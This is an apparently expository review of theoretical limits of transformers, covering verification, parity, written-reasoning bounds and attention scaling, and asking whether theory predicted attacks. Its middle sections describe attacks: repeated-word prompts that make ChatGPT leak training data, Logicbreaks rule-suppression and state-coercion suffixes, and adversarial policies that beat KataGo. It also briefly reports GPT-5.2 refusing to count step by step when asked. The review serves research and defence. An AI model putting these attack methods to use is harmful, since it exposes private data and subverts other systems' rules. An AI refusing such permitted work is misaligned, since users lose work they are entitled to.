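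The algorithm found overwhelming strings. The bound hardly changed for short fixed strings but dropped sharply at about 180 tokens and again at about 350. The 24 words of the *Hamlet* passage alone can be ordered in more than $10^{21}$ ways, so no tester could have established the result by trying them all. In some cases the guarantee still held as the model generated more text, but with the Hemingway sentence or news sentences as the fixed string, it stopped holding after a few tokens.

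Still, these proofs cover a very limited model. With a single layer, it can detect the order of the free words only through how rotary encoding affects the last token's attention scores. It was also only predicting the next word, so there was no correct answer for it to get wrong. To prove an actual error, the free text must determine the correct answer, as in another example from Stambler and colleagues. The lines `a = 1` and `b = a + 1` run without error in that order, but when they are reversed, the program uses `a` before defining it. A model that provably ignores the order of these lines must misjudge whether one version runs.

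### Why the bounds become too loose with more layers

Stambler and colleagues say that their method extends easily to more layers but that the bounds become too loose to be useful. A bound for several layers multiplies the worst cases of the individual layers, even though there may be no single input that produces all of them. If each layer's bound is three times too high, the bound for 12 layers is about 530,000 times too high. The algorithm would then nearly always return "Inconclusive", even for a model that ignores the free text.

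*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows how these losses arise. In a standard one-layer model, fixing the last token also fixes the query. Ataei proves that an efficient algorithm can then find the exact worst case for one head. From the second layer on, the free text also affects the query. If each entry of the query and keys can vary within a range, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

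Practical methods avoid this difficulty by bounding one operation at a time, but this loses information about which changes can occur together. For instance, layer normalisation in GPT-2 small computes the spread of a vector's 768 entries. If a change to the vector has length $\rho$, the squares of the changes to its entries add up to $\rho^2$. A method that treats the entries separately has to allow each one to change by the full $\rho$, as if they could all do so at once. This overestimates the effect on the spread by a factor of 767.

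Across parts of GPT-2 small, Ataei calculated a median overestimate of about 140 for the part of one block's response that remains after a straight-line approximation. CROWN, a widely used verification method, usually gave even looser bounds.

Ataei also developed a tighter method for a single head, which beat CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small but took a median of 382 seconds for a head reading 13 tokens. Checking all 144 heads separately would therefore take about 15 hours, and would not show how they act together. The main tests also changed each token's vector by at most 2% of its length, while replacing one word with another usually changes it far more. Extending the method to several layers is still an open problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have robustness guarantees, reports that no transformer is known to have guarantees as strong as those for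 convolutional networks, the older design common in image recognition.

### How hard verification is in general

Better bounds may help with particular models, but no method can be fast on every transformer. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2026) studies an idealised transformer that uses hard attention and accepts or rejects each string. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the problem is among the hardest solvable with memory exponential in the size of the transformer's description. Under standard assumptions, the running time must grow doubly exponentially in that size. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same strings is equally hard.

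The reason is that a small transformer can require an enormous input. It can, for example, accept only strings that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a separator after each number. Each separator attends to the previous one and checks that the number has gone up by one. One more bit makes the transformer only slightly larger but roughly doubles the length of the shortest string it accepts. The full proof combines many such counts. It produces transformers whose size grows only as a power of $n$, but whose shortest accepted string has at least

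$$2^{2^n}$$

symbols. At $n = 5$ this is over 4 billion, and at $n = 10$ it is more than $10^{308}$. A tester who tried every string of up to a million symbols could see nothing but rejections and still not know whether the transformer ever accepts one.

The result is about the worst case, and strings of that length are too long for a commercial model to receive. Training may never produce such counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot contain them, since these might be easier to verify. But even a model with a limited input length has far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

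Another option is to verify a simpler program in place of the transformer. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) do this with C-RASP, the small language based on counting. They learn a program from example strings and translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification tools. Learning and verification together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark task, although no algorithm can verify every C-RASP program.

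A tester could learn such a program from a model's answers and use the tools to compare it with a correct program. Any string on which the two programs differ would be a promising input for the model. But a proof about the learned program does not apply to the model, because the model may behave differently on strings outside the examples. Jiang and colleagues point out that exact translations into C-RASP exist only for certain idealised transformers.

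### Testing everything from the smallest size up

For small inputs, none of this is necessary. Sato's zero-error horizon comes from trying every input in order of size until the model makes a mistake, which requires no access to the weights and no assumptions about the network. Sato measured it for GPT-5.2 on four tasks:

| Task | Measure of size | Zero-error horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
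| Parity | length of the string | 4 | 11000, answered "odd" |
| Balanced brackets | length of the string | 10 | a string of 11 brackets, judged balanced |
| Multiplication | larger of the two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82, answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Fewest colours for a graph | number of points | 4 | a graph that needs two colours, answered "three" |

The last task is to find how many colours are needed if linked points must have different colours. The bracket error is especially surprising because a string of 11 brackets can never balance. The version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often got this type of string wrong in the web interface.

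The horizons rest on very different amounts of evidence. The model correctly answered only 30 parity strings, 2,046 bracket strings and 15,876 products before the length at which it first failed on each task. The horizons therefore do not show that GPT-5.2 is better at brackets than at parity by any common standard. They also apply only to one prompt and to a model that always picks its most likely token.

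Within these limits, the horizon is exact, but exhaustive testing takes too much computation for anything but small problems. Sato's best speed-up was about tenfold, which extends the search over bit strings by only about three bits. Sato concludes that going much further will probably require mathematical and formal methods, but those currently fail beyond one layer.

### What an error on five bits means

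GPT-5.2's error on 11000 does not confirm the theorems about parity, because their limit applies only as strings grow, and a five-bit string is far too short. Dilution does not explain the error either, since each bit is one of only five.

That leaves the tokeniser, the training and the prompt, which a tester can check separately. If the errors disappear when commas separate the bits, the tokeniser was probably responsible. If they disappear when the question is worded differently, the model could do the task but did not apply what it had learned. If a little extra training on some of the strings also corrects the others, the problem was learnability.

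The pattern of errors gives further clues about their cause. In Sato's tests of Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the model with 1.5 billion parameters got every product of numbers up to 20 right but answered 42 to 1 × 21, which looks like a gap in a memorised table. Of the largest model's errors, 90% were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, as if it had made a mistake in carrying. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82, which was off by 100, fits this second pattern. A limit on long inputs should leave short inputs unaffected and cause more errors as the inputs grow, so it would not produce a gap at 1 × 21 or an isolated error at five bits.

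A test of such a limit therefore has to start at input sizes where the model makes almost no mistakes. GPT-5.2 had hardly any such sizes on parity because it already made errors at five bits, so longer strings would only have produced more of the same errors. The code review example is more suitable if the model reliably finds the changed symbol in a short file.

Training on short strings could well correct the model's answer for the string 11000. A tester who attributed that error to the theorem would wrongly predict that training could not fix it. But correcting this answer would not show that the model can compute parity on strings of 10,000 bits.

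## Has theory found an attack before testers did?

It is easier to explain a known failure than to predict a new one, so the dates matter. If a theorem appeared before the attack, it may have told testers where to look. If it appeared afterwards, it can still explain the attack or help someone extend it. In three of the six cases below, the attack came first, and in two, theory led to it:

| Attack | How people found it | When the theory appeared |
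|---|---|---|
| Making ChatGPT reveal training data by having it repeat a word | testing, 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Causing the same internal error without exact repetition | study of one model's weights, 2025 | 2025 |
| Hiding a one-token error in code | a test based on a theorem, 2025 | 2025 |
| Making small trained models break rules | theory, 2025 | 2025 |
| Making large language models break rules | automated search, 2023 | 2025 |
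| Beating Go programs by encircling their stones | automated search, 2022 | 2023 and 2024 |

### Repeating one word

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word, could stop repeating it and write out text it had memorised in training. The attack takes no skill and can expose text that the company did not mean to release. The team also noticed that the internal vectors of the repeated word came to resemble that of the start marker. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that Nasr's team had only an intuitive explanation for this.

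Barbero and colleagues published their collapse theorem the following year. The theorem implies that a model will miscount a long run of identical tokens, but not that it will start reproducing its training data.

In March 2025, Yona and colleagues proved a result closer to the attack. If a prompt begins with $k$ fixed tokens, such as an instruction, and continues with $n$ copies of one token, then as $n$ grows, the final vector converges to the one the model would produce if its entire input were a single copy of that token. Unlike the collapse theorem, this result doesn't require positional information to fade with distance, so it covers rotary encoding (RoPE).

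The reason can be seen in the first layer, where dilution leaves the fixed tokens with almost none of the attention as the number of copies grows. The rest goes to the copies, which all have the same value, so the weighted average approaches that value. A token alone in the input can attend only to itself, so its result is exactly that value. In Llama-2-7B, Yona and colleagues saw clear convergence within 500 copies.

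### How the model mistakes a copy for the first token

This confusion does more than weaken the instruction, because many models treat the first token in a special way and direct a large share of their attention to it. Yona and colleagues traced how Llama-2-7B does this:

1. Heads in the first attention layer look for tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends to itself, which leaves a recognisable mark on its vector.
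2. Soon afterwards, one or two neurons respond to the mark and make the vector much longer.
3. Later layers give the long vector a large share of their attention.

When one word repeats many times, a head that attends to other tokens has mostly copies of the current token to attend to. The layer then marks each copy as if it were the first token, and later layers attend to the copies far too much. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons from step 2, the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated words became much shorter, which confirms that both depend on these neurons.

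The effect took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. These models are similar in size and design, and a tester could not have predicted from the theorem that one would need about nine times as many repetitions as another. Some words did not trigger the effect in Llama-2 at all, although the theorem covers every token. They may need more repetitions, or the model may recognise them as repeats in some other way.

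Yona and colleagues then used their knowledge of the circuit to extend the attack. In Llama-2, different heads mark different groups of tokens. An input of different tokens from the same group can therefore trigger the error, and a filter that looks for repeated words would miss it. In one example with two such tokens and no start marker, the second token's vector was almost as long as the first's (16.5 against 18.4), although only the first should have been long.

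Yona and colleagues found this new variant by examining the weights of one model, not by applying the theorem, which covers only identical tokens. The other models they studied did not have the same first-layer behaviour. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often the variant makes a model leak training data.

They also don't know how the extra attention leads to a leak. In their example of ordinary repetition, Pythia-12B received 50 copies of a short word and then wrote a passage about 3D printing. The passage resembled a page from a website in the model's training data, but the wording was different, so this is weak evidence that the model had memorised the page.

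Their simple repair records the neuron's activity at the second token, where there should be no mark, and uses that value at all later positions. Across three models and five standard benchmarks, scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, although all five of Mistral's scores fell, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The model no longer treats the copies as the start of the text, but it may still miscount them because the first attention layer still can't distinguish a long run of one token from a single copy.

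Theorists could have predicted part of this attack. Hahn's 2019 work already included the idea that a fixed number of tokens loses influence as the input grows, which suggests that a model's instructions might stop affecting its output after enough repetitions. But theorists could not have predicted the leak without also knowing how trained models treat the first token, which no theorem about expressivity covers.

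### Tests that started from a limit

Pasten and colleagues' test with faulty Python code is a better example of theory coming first. Their continuity theorem led them to check whether models notice one-token errors, and they found a weakness, although they did not show that continuity caused it.

The 2026 work on copying is harder to classify. Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers must fail to copy a long enough run of one letter, but testers had seen ChatGPT fail at a similar task three years earlier. Wen and colleagues found new failures in GPT-5.5 and other leading models, but they got the idea for their repetitive test strings from studies of how trained models copy text, not from a proof that transformers can't do it.

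### Attacking a model that can follow the rules

The clearest case of theory coming first is *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a task that a small transformer can do perfectly, rather than from a limit, and analyzes how an attacker could disrupt it.

The task is to apply rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". One example uses the video game Minecraft, where a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. A player who starts with a sheep and a log can make wool and a stick in the first round, string in the second and the fishing rod in the third.

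Xue and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one head can carry out each round correctly, up to a chosen input length. For $n$ items, its vectors need only $2n$ entries. The current state $s$ has a 1 for every item the player has and a 0 for every other item. Each rule has a vector $\beta$ with a 1 for the item it produces. In logic, the new state combines these vectors with OR, but attention has to approximate this with a sum:

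$$\tilde{s} = s + \sum_{\text{rules that apply}} \beta \;+\; \varepsilon$$

The small error $\varepsilon$ arises because softmax gives some weight to every position. The network after attention then turns each entry back into 0 or 1, even when two rules produce the same item and their sum is 2.

The sum is safe as long as no entry is negative. But suppose an attacker appends a false rule that also applies when the player has wool, but whose entry for string is −1. The real rule adds 1 and the false rule subtracts 1, so the model never makes string and can't make the fishing rod either.

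Xue and colleagues derived three attacks from this weakness:

- **Rule suppression** cancels a rule, as in this example.
- **Fact amnesia** makes the model forget an item it already has.
- **State coercion** uses large positive and negative entries to force the model into any state the attacker chooses.

They then tried the attacks on models with the GPT-2 design that had learned the task from examples. Rule suppression and fact amnesia had high success rates after a small change, repeating the key part of the added text. The suffix for state coercion failed, but an optimisation program found others that worked in 57% to 77% of cases. The construction had correctly suggested that state coercion was possible, but not how to carry it out on a trained model.

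The optimisation program also found suffixes that suppress a rule by drawing attention away from it instead of cancelling its result. Xue and colleagues prove that such suffixes exist under a mild condition on the attention weights, but the attack they had derived from their construction did not use this method.

These attacks on small models count as real predictions, and two of them succeeded. But the attacker had to insert vectors directly into the input, including negative entries that may not correspond to any word, which allows far more freedom than typing text.

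### From small models to chatbots

For language models, Xue and colleagues used an existing search algorithm, GCG, which Zou and colleagues had published in 2023. It looks for a string of tokens that makes a model begin its reply with a chosen text. On versions of GPT-2 trained on the Minecraft problems, the success rates were:

| | Derived attack on small models | GCG on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | succeeded | 14–21% |
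| Rule suppression | succeeded | 11–29% |
| State coercion | failed | 100% |

This order is the reverse of what one would expect from the small models. Perhaps it is easier to make a language model write an arbitrary sentence than to make it leave out one step and get the rest right. When success required only that the targeted step be missing, fact amnesia and rule suppression succeeded in 21% to 46% of cases.

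Xue and colleagues also looked for signs of their theory in the strings GCG had found. In successful fact amnesia and state coercion attacks, the strings contained, on average, more than half of the item words from the attacker's target answer. Replacing those words with "and" reduced the success rate of state coercion to 10% or less. In their theory, an item word acts like a large positive entry for its item. But language models tend to repeat words from the prompt, which could explain the result without the theory.

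Xue and colleagues also found that attention moved in the predicted direction. When they gave Llama 3 8B a common type of request to disregard earlier instructions, attention to the relevant rule fell in all 32 layers. The test used only 15 prompts, and any added text takes some attention away from the rest, so part of the fall may be unrelated to the attack. They describe the connection between their theory and large models as "only correlational". For these models, the theory may explain attacks that people already knew about.

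Even so, a tester who looked only at tasks that transformers can't do would have missed this weakness. The transformer in the proof follows every rule correctly on normal inputs, but the way it follows them makes it vulnerable. A proof that a model can do a task may therefore be as useful to an attacker as a proof that it can't.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a board, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Go programs have been stronger than the best humans since the 2010s, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat such programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

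Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacking program got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo did 10 million steps of search per move. Yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the program's games and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

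Theory played no part in the discovery. Wang and colleagues write that they learned of this weakness only after training the program. Others may already have noticed that Go programs misjudge rings, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it.

### Explaining the rings afterwards

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in early 2023, in the discussion of the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggested that the network counts liberties by passing a running total along the group. For example, if a count of 3 reached a stone from the east and that stone added one liberty, the network would pass 4 to the west.

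This works for a group with branches but no loops. In a ring, the totals can go round more than once, so the same liberties are counted again. If the totals travel twice around a ring with 4 liberties, the group seems to have 8 and looks much safer than it is. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it has already counted. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training did little to reward such a method.

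Wu was more than 70% confident that this was the main reason for the failure. The explanation is about learnability, since the network could perhaps do better but had too few examples to learn from. Wu did not predict whether a transformer would have the same problem.

Other evidence also suggests that the usual limits don't explain this failure. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, in a position where this affected neither the likely winner nor the best next moves, yet KataGo's assessment changed dramatically. This is an instability failure, whereas the proofs about dilution and continuity predict invariance failures, in which the output stays the same when it should change.

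### Does a transformer avoid the trap?

If convolution caused the vulnerability, a transformer might do better, because any point on the board can attend to any other in a single layer. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a 16-layer transformer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program as just short of superhuman.

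The transformer-based program was vulnerable to the same trap. The original attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it, and 78% after further training. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and so may never face an opponent that builds such positions.

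They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter suggested that two newer attacks work in a related way, by delaying the collapse until it is more steps away than the network can detect. Both suggestions came after the attacks, and neither used a theorem about transformers.

A theorist could have predicted that Go programs would have trouble with connected groups of stones. To count a group's liberties, a program must work out which stones belong to it. This resembles deciding whether a network of links connects two points. If a standard conjecture holds, a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve that problem for networks of every size. A Go program of fixed depth should therefore misjudge some groups on a large enough board.

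But a real board may be too small for a depth limit to explain these errors. If a transformer could double its reach every two layers, as in the shortcut for tracking swaps, 16 layers would cover 256 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board, which has 121 points. A depth limit should also cause errors on long groups that don't form a ring, but Wu reports that KataGo judged similar positions correctly once the ring was broken.

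Misjudging ladders, a much older weakness of Go programs, looks more like a failure to follow a chain of steps. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it diagonally across the board. The players have almost no choices, but the sequence can last for dozens of moves, and its result depends on stones on the far side of the board. Wang and colleagues report that programs often misjudge ladders, especially when they search little. KataGo avoids the problem by computing ladders in a separate routine and feeding the results to the network. This weakness was already known when Wang and colleagues began their work, so it can't count as a prediction either.

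### Training against the encircling attack

If KataGo's only problem was that it saw too few rings in training, more examples should help. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its training games started from positions with rings. Within months, the original attacking program won almost no games against it. But after more training, the attacking program won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that was using enough search to play at a superhuman level.

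Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network and an attacking program against each other for nine rounds. The final attacking program still won 42% of games against the final network, even when the network searched heavily. A separate attacking program, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network, won 81% when the network searched moderately but only 4% when it searched more. The examples helped the network cope with the kinds of rings it had practised on, but it did not learn a general rule and still lost to new kinds that a human would find no harder.

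A hybrid design may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which significantly reduces the encircling program's success rate from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

KataGo has released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that the network is stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but does not mention rings. Theorists could predict how this network will fail before anyone attacks it. If limited depth causes the errors, the network should misjudge long groups whether or not they form a ring, and extra layers should increase the length at which the errors begin. If a lack of suitable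 training games causes them, it should misjudge only the rings, and extra layers should make little difference.

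## Do written reasoning, tools and new designs remove the failures?

Nearly all the limits discussed so far apply to a single forward pass. Developers can get around them by having the model write out intermediate steps, hand the work to a program, or use a form of attention that stays focused as the input grows. Written reasoning already removes most failures on the simple tasks in the theoretical literature, at least up to about a hundred items. But the number of steps has to grow with the input, which gives attackers a new target.

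### Each written token adds a pass

To find the parity of 10110010, a model can write a running total after each bit, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last total gives the answer, which is even. Each total depends only on the previous total and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2, however long the string is.

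Written reasoning also lifts the limit on depth. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so it can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer, which is impossible within one pass. A 32-layer model that writes eight tokens can therefore perform up to 256 layers of computation in sequence.

Writing the running total also makes parity easier to learn. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that small transformers trained to write the total succeeded on strings of up to 500 bits. It also cites Hahn and Rofin's finding that written steps greatly reduce sharpness, the fragility that keeps training from finding a single-pass solution.

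Each step still relies on attention to find the right bit. In the example, the next bit is always seven places before the last token, but in a string of a million bits it would be 999,999 places back. If the string repeats itself, the model could attend to the wrong bit, as it does when copying.

### How many steps a model needs

A model that always writes ten tokens before it answers still passes through a fixed number of layers, a few hundred in total, so the limits on fixed depth still apply. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a theorem that, even if the number of steps grows with $\log n$, a soft-attention transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve.

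Counting the possible chains shows why. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and there are only about a million chains of 20 zeros and ones. A circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would write at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and it contains the answer. This shortcut fails for a running total with a million entries, because the number of possible chains has about 300,000 digits.

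If the number of written reasoning steps can grow as a power of $n$, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These problems include tracking swaps among five objects, since the model can write down the arrangement after each swap.

Amiri and colleagues proved that under hard attention, the number of steps for parity must grow in proportion to $n$. They extend Hahn's method of fixing some of the bits. Suppose that method leaves 900,000 of a million bits free, and that fixing another 1,000 bits is always enough to determine one written token. If the model writes 500 tokens, fixing 500,000 more bits determines all of them, including the answer, and leaves 400,000 bits free. Flipping any one of those changes the parity but not the model's answer.

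To avoid this failure, the model in the example must write at least 900 tokens. This minimum is proportional to the length of the string but less than a thousandth of it, so the theorem doesn't show that a model needs one step per bit. In the experiments, models needed much closer to one step per bit. When Amiri and colleagues trained models to write only every $k$th total, the models succeeded up to a $k$ of about 3.

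The tokens also have to carry information. If a model with hard attention writes only dots before it answers, the number of dots it needs to compute parity grows faster than any power of $n$. In training, dots helped much less than running totals, even when there were many more dots than bits.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, proved similar bounds in BAPO, the model of computation that limits how much information passes from the first part of the input to the second. They construct pairs of inputs that have different correct answers but lead to exactly the same written reasoning, so the answer to one of them must be wrong. The table combines results from both papers, leaving out constant factors:

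| Task | Steps must grow at least as fast as | Steps that are enough | Model of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n$ | hard attention |
| Product of two $n$-digit binary numbers | $n$ | $n \log n$ | hard attention |
| Median of $n$ numbers | $n$ | $n$ | hard attention |
| Majority of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n \log n$ | BAPO |
| Finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last one, give a multiple of $m$ | $n$ | $n$ | BAPO |
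| Finding a path among $v$ points with $e$ links | $e$ | $v^2$ | BAPO |

Following a chain of $k$ look-ups takes only $k$ steps in BAPO, however long the list is. A tester who wants the reasoning to take more steps should therefore lengthen the chain, since lengthening only the list may add few steps.

The two models of computation give different results for parity. In BAPO, parity needs no written steps because one bit is enough to summarise the first part of the string. Neither model guarantees anything about real transformers. BAPO has no proved relation to them, and Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention network computes parity without writing any steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some soft-attention transformer could learn a much shorter chain of thought for any of their tasks.

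More specifically, their analysis of multiplication predicts that the middle digits of a product are the hardest because they are the most sensitive. A transformer they trained to multiply 12-digit binary numbers without written steps was much less accurate on the middle digits than at either end. Sato found that GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was wrong only in the middle digit, although a single error could easily be a coincidence.

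### Results with reasoning switched on

In the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, language models failed most tasks when they had to answer immediately. With the same prompts and a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128, including parity, majority and finding a path through a network. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1.

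These exceptions don't look like limits on computation. Altabaa and colleagues think the bracket failures probably come from the long lists the task requires as answers. On binary addition, 3% to 25% of the answers, depending on the format, used up the token budget before they were complete, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Excluding these incomplete answers would raise accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some sizes, but GPT-5 would still fail the task at the largest size.

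Tomlinson and colleagues measured how many tokens GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on 500 examples of each task at sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 soon fell to random guessing on majority, number matching and paths. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to problem size. On tasks that are easy in BAPO, such as finding the largest number, it used far fewer tokens, and the number often stopped growing as the problems got larger.

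Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority at size 101, about 80 to 90 per bit, but was right only about 75% of the time. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much a given model will write, and writing a lot doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Newer models do well on longer chains too. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can work out which items are equivalent, for example that $a = c$ follows from $a = b$ and $b = c$. At size 144, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and GPT-5-mini had error rates of about 1%. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an error rate of about 22%, much lower than DeepSeek's models without reasoning.

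The remaining errors tend to build up as the chain gets longer. If each step is right 99.99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 1,000 steps is right 90% of the time, but a chain of 10,000 is right 37% of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's error rate stayed below 1% but rose with chain length in this way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which asks models to fill in hidden parts of formal proofs, finds that the difficulty for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 now lies in "maintaining a consistent global state across hundreds of steps". On a set of 50 problems, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 by one measure of accuracy but scored half as high as GPT-5.2 by a stricter one.

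### Handing the count to a program

One line of code, `text.count("1") % 2`, computes parity exactly at any length. If the program can read the string from a file, the model writes the same few tokens whether the string has a thousand bits or a billion, so neither the limits on a forward pass nor the lower bounds on reasoning matter. Amiri et al. and Tomlinson et al. both mention tools as a way around their bounds, but neither group tested them.

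If the string is in the prompt, the model usually has to copy it into the code first. The number of written tokens then grows with $n$ again, and a copying error can make the result wrong. Even leading models sometimes drop a rare flipped bit when copying a repetitive string, and one missing 1 reverses the parity. An attacker who controls the data could choose such a string, and the program would then run correctly on an incorrect copy.

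The model must also decide to use the tool. Tomlinson and colleagues saw a similar problem with written steps. When they turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones step by step, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. With internal reasoning on, it solved the task almost perfectly. A model may be most likely to skip the tool on short inputs such as 11000, because they look too easy to need a program. Developers can avoid this by having their software run the count every time.

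Tools help less when nobody can write a short program for the task. A compiler catches every syntax error, however long the file, so it would prevent the failures that Pasten and colleagues found in models checking Python code. But no compiler reports that `<=` should have been `<`, and a test catches the mistake only if it covers the boundary case.

### Attention that keeps its focus

Chiang and Cholak's remedy for dilution was to multiply attention scores by $\log n$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, turned this into a general replacement for the softmax:

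$$\alpha_i = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of position $i$, and each head learns its own value of $s$. If one position's score exceeds all the others by more than $1/s$, its weight approaches 1 as the input grows. If the advantage is smaller, the weight still fades, but slowly. With $s = 0.43$, the threshold is about 2.3, and the weights of a position that stands out from otherwise equal ones are:

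| Tokens | Ordinary softmax, advantage 5 | Scaled, advantage 5 | Scaled, advantage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.9996 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.999998 | 0.17 |

When Nakanishi let a model learn a separate multiplier for every input length, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified model that $\log n$ is the critical rate. All the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction if the scaling is weaker, and each token attends only to itself if it is stronger. They note that Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending the input length of models with rotary encoding, already scale attention.

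In Nakanishi's main test, models had to retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. With scaling, a model with 162 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, did this reasonably well on texts about ten times as long, while the standard version failed on all but short ones. Scaling added only 144 parameters. But Nakanishi also changed a setting of the rotary encoding by a factor of 50 after training, and this alone made the standard model worse even on short texts. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of scaling.

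Adding the scaling to an existing model works less well than training with it. When Nakanishi replaced the softmax after training, the model retrieved better than the standard model but far worse than one trained with the scaling from the start, and its predictions on short texts got worse.

Other designs show similar gains. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that the scaling improved retrieval from long texts with almost every positional encoding tested, so a better encoding alone isn't enough. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) finds that, in a model that mixes ordinary attention with a kind that needs less compute, a multiplier that grows with position works better than a constant one, and a constant one works better than none.

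A more radical change is to give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In the simplest version of this sparse attention, the weight of position $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. If one position has a score of 2 and all the others have 0, then $\tau$ is 1 and that position gets the full weight, whether there are three tokens or a million.

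*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proved that sparse attention can avoid representational collapse. In a constructed example, the final vectors of two nearly identical inputs stayed apart at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will keep every pair apart.

Their best design reached 95.3% accuracy on a look-up task with 65,000 tokens after training on inputs of only 64 tokens. Each head adjusts its sparsity to the text and its length, because a fixed setting can discard too many relevant tokens as the input grows. Sparse attention can also be harder to run efficiently. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for data tables, notes that alternatives to the softmax need specialised code and don't work with the fast routines written for it, whereas scaling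 the scores is compatible with those routines.

Sharper attention has a security risk that these tests don't measure. In a long prompt, dilution leaves an attacker's token with almost no weight, but scaling could give it nearly all of a head's attention. A change that reduces invariance failures could therefore make instability failures easier to cause. This would fit what Pasten and colleagues saw, which was that models reacted more strongly to stray digits when attention was scaled.

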